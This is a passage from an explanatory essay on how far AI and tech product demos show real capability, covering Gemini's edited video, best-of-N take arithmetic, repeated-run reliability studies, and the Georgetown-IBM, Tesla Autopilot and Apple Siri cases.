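The other view is that when nobody outside the company can test a system, a demo serves as evidence regardless of the company's intent, so it must represent ordinary use. Coldewey wrote in TechCrunch that Google had managed to "poison the well", and asked how anyone could now trust the company's claims about what its model could do.

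People can discount a demo properly only if they know roughly how much it exaggerates. Phone buyers can compare the sample photos with their own. In December 2023, nobody outside Google could compare the video with Gemini Ultra itself, so sceptical viewers couldn't tell whether to allow for a little editing or dismiss the whole film. If viewers disbelieve every demo, though, a company whose system really works has no way to show it.

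For unreleased systems, the second view is more convincing. A company can still make an illustration, but it has to label the illustration as one because viewers can't check it against the real system.

### Four claims

A successful demo can seem to show that the system did the task once, does it reliably, does it without help, and does it at the speed shown in a product people can use.

A genuine output proves that a system succeeded once. That can be important if no earlier system had managed the task. One success is sometimes all anyone needs, as when a model finds a correct mathematical proof, but an assistant that guides a blind person across a room has to get it right every time.

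*Reliability* is how often a system succeeds when the same task is repeated, and one recording gives almost no information about it. Whether the system worked unaided depends on what people did before and during the recording. Gemini did give the answer about rock, paper, scissors, but after someone had given it a hint. A laboratory may also demonstrate a model on faster hardware than customers will get, or never release the model.

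### How selection changes the odds

Google has not said how many attempts it made at any scene, so this example is only illustrative. If a film has ten scenes and the model has an independent 50% chance of success in each, its chance of succeeding in all ten with one attempt at each is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the crew tries each scene five times and keeps the best attempt. A scene fails only if all five attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance of a flawless film is then (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or about 73%, even though the model hasn't changed.

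The table repeats the calculation for better models.

| Chance of success in each scene | Flawless on the first single take | Flawless film from the best of five tries per scene |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 73% |
| 80% | 11% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 35% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | More than 99.9% |

The last column shows why a flawless edited film is weak evidence of reliability. A model that succeeds 99% of the time is only about 1.4 times as likely to yield one as a model that succeeds half the time, but it is more than 900 times as likely to get through a single take on the first try.

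Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how easily the film crew can get a successful take by retrying. If the model always fails at a particular scene, more attempts won't help, and the crew has to drop the scene or give the model a hint.

### What repeated runs show

Researchers now measure reliability directly by giving AI systems the same task many times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. In each attempt, the model talked to a simulated customer and used software tools to change the company's records. A program then checked whether the records were correct and whether the model had changed anything else. The researchers reset everything and repeated each task 20 times.

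Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, averaged 51.7%, close to the coin-flip in the example above. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks and every time on 10.9%.

Those figures also show that Qwen's chance of success varied from task to task. It succeeded on all 20 tries on about 11% of tasks and failed every try on another 11%. If it had had a 51.7% chance on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about two tasks in a million. On the remaining 78%, it succeeded at least once and failed at least once, so a film crew with 20 tries could have shown a success and cut the failures.

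Many failed attempts also ended tidily after the model had made valid changes to the records, so someone who watched only the conversation could have mistaken them for successes. These were typed office tasks, so the results can't be used to estimate how often Gemini failed in 2023, but they do show that even recent models can complete a task once and still be far from reliable at it.

Other studies have found the same gap between passing a task once and passing it consistently. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI agents attempted each of 50 tasks five times. They passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so a single successful run did not show which tasks they could pass consistently.

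In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They score the consistency of results on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Users of a system with a low score can't predict what they will get, but someone can still make a demo of it because that takes only one good run. The researchers also reword the instructions to see whether performance drops, which is a useful test for any demo that depended on carefully chosen prompts.

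### Earlier demonstrations

#### Georgetown and IBM, 1954

On 7 January 1954 in New York, Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English. Hutchins describes it in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* as a small experiment with 250 words and six grammar rules. According to a contemporary account in Hutchins (1994), the sentences covered politics, law, mathematics, chemistry, metallurgy, communications and military affairs, and the machine translated them "without human intervention".

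Before the demonstration, the Georgetown scholars chose the vocabulary, worked out which rules of syntax it needed and reduced those rules to six instructions. Covering seven subjects made the system look broad, but its 250 words averaged only about 36 per subject, so the demonstrators had to choose sentences it could handle.

The size of the vocabulary was not hidden. The New York Herald Tribune gave it in a report that Hutchins quotes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. The New York Times suggested that the demonstration might be the culmination of "centuries of search by scholars". People came to expect high-quality automatic translation soon, an expectation that History of Information calls "quite unrealistic".

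This case is a problem for Android Authority's advice to trust live demos, because the audience in New York was watching one. Repeated runs would not have helped much either, since a fixed program should translate the same sentence the same way each time. The system could have been reliable on its prepared sentences and still useless on a newspaper. Success on chosen material did not show that the machine could handle anything else, a limit that none of the four claims quite covers.

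#### Tesla, 2016

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through California. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the car drove itself with "no human input at all".

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a July 2022 deposition that Tesla had prepared by using 3D mapping on a predetermined route, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2023). Drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show it parking with no driver.

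The reported testimony does not establish whether anyone took control during the footage Tesla used. Even if nobody did, the map helped the car, and viewers could not see the runs in which a person had to step in. The testimony is clearer about the product, because Elluswamy answered "It does not" when a lawyer asked whether the video showed how Autopilot performed in a production car at the time.

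He said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", much as Vinyals later said that the Gemini video illustrated what user experiences "could look like". That may accurately describe the company's intention. But Musk and the video's caption both presented the car as already driving itself. The deposition came from a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018, and the lawyer for the driver's widow called it "obviously misleading" to show the video without a disclaimer.

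The disclosure also came very late, whereas Google published its typed prompts on launch day. The New York Times had reported the mapping and the crash in 2021 from anonymous sources, but Elluswamy was the first Tesla employee to confirm how the company had made the video, almost six years after its release.

#### Apple's Siri, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Apple showed a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could answer questions using personal information on a phone. In an advertisement that autumn, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of someone Ramsey had met at a restaurant a month earlier. Apple delayed the features in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisement.

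The Apple commentator John Gruber pointed out that Apple had not shown journalists the features in person, even in a scripted demo run by its own staff. He called the presentation "a concept video", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation*. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, replied that the company had filmed "real working software". He said the software worked until users "got off the beaten path", and that Apple could not make it reliable enough in time. Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, added that the error rate was too high.

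If they were right, this is an unusually clear example of a system that could do what a demo showed, but not reliably. Federighi told Tom's Guide in *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that Apple had been highly confident of shipping the features by December 2024 or the following spring, then found it had to switch to a different underlying design. But both executives had an interest in this account. GZERO Media's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it. Such a prototype can still produce a good clip, so both descriptions may be true. 9to5Mac asked how many takes Apple had needed, and the executives' answers didn't settle the question.

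Some buyers said they had treated Apple's demo as a description of the product. They sued, arguing that Apple had misled them into paying more for their iPhones (The Daily Record, *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M*, 2026). Apple agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing (Gioino, *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*, 2026), so the case doesn't establish that the advertising was false.

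In June 2026 Apple presented its next attempt, a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI, and let developers test it the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC*, described it as delivering the improvements promised in 2024. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, reviewed it favourably after a month with the test version. The public got a beta on 14 September, iClarified reported in *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026).

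Apple had by then used Google's Gemini models to help train the system, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). The system's success therefore doesn't show that the 2024 software was close to ready. But outside developers could check this presentation the same day, instead of waiting two years as they did to try the features Apple showed in 2024.

### Which practices close which gap

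A single take, like those Google used for Project Astra, rules out splicing but can't show how many takes came before it. In the ten-scene example, a model that succeeds in each scene 80% of the time would need about nine takes on average to produce a flawless one, which a crew could manage in a day. A model that succeeds 50% of the time would need about a thousand. A single take is therefore good evidence that a system isn't very unreliable, but it can't distinguish a fairly good system from an excellent one unless the company also publishes the number of takes. It also can't reveal preparation, since Tesla could have filmed a mapped route without a cut.

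A visible timer shows how fast the system responded in the demo, provided it runs continuously through the whole exchange. It doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, and viewers would still not know whether customers will get the same hardware or whether the system will slow down when millions of people use it.

Full prompt logs show whether the model had hints or worked examples. To be useful, they have to include failed attempts and any standing instructions the model received before the conversation began. Chen's post revealed several hints but did not show how often Gemini needed them. Logs can also miss help given outside the prompt, such as a map of the route or a person choosing which frames to send.

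Only success rates over repeated runs directly address doubts about reliability. They need a fair number of runs, because a system that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The company also chooses the tasks and the scoring method, and Google's MMLU comparison showed how much a favourable method can affect the result. The 1954 audience could have learned nothing about how the system handled ordinary Russian from a high success rate on prepared tasks.

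Public access is the strongest check on a demo, because outsiders can choose their own tasks, time the answers and leave out the hints. Federighi said in 2025 that Apple would name a date for the new Siri only when it was ready for people to try, which is a sensible rule for any company that has shown something too early. But individual reviewers seldom repeat a task often enough to measure reliability, and the version they test may differ from the one in the demo. When a system is too risky or too expensive to release immediately, the company can invite outsiders to a supervised session and let them bring tasks its staff have not seen, as the reporter with the tattoo did with Astra.
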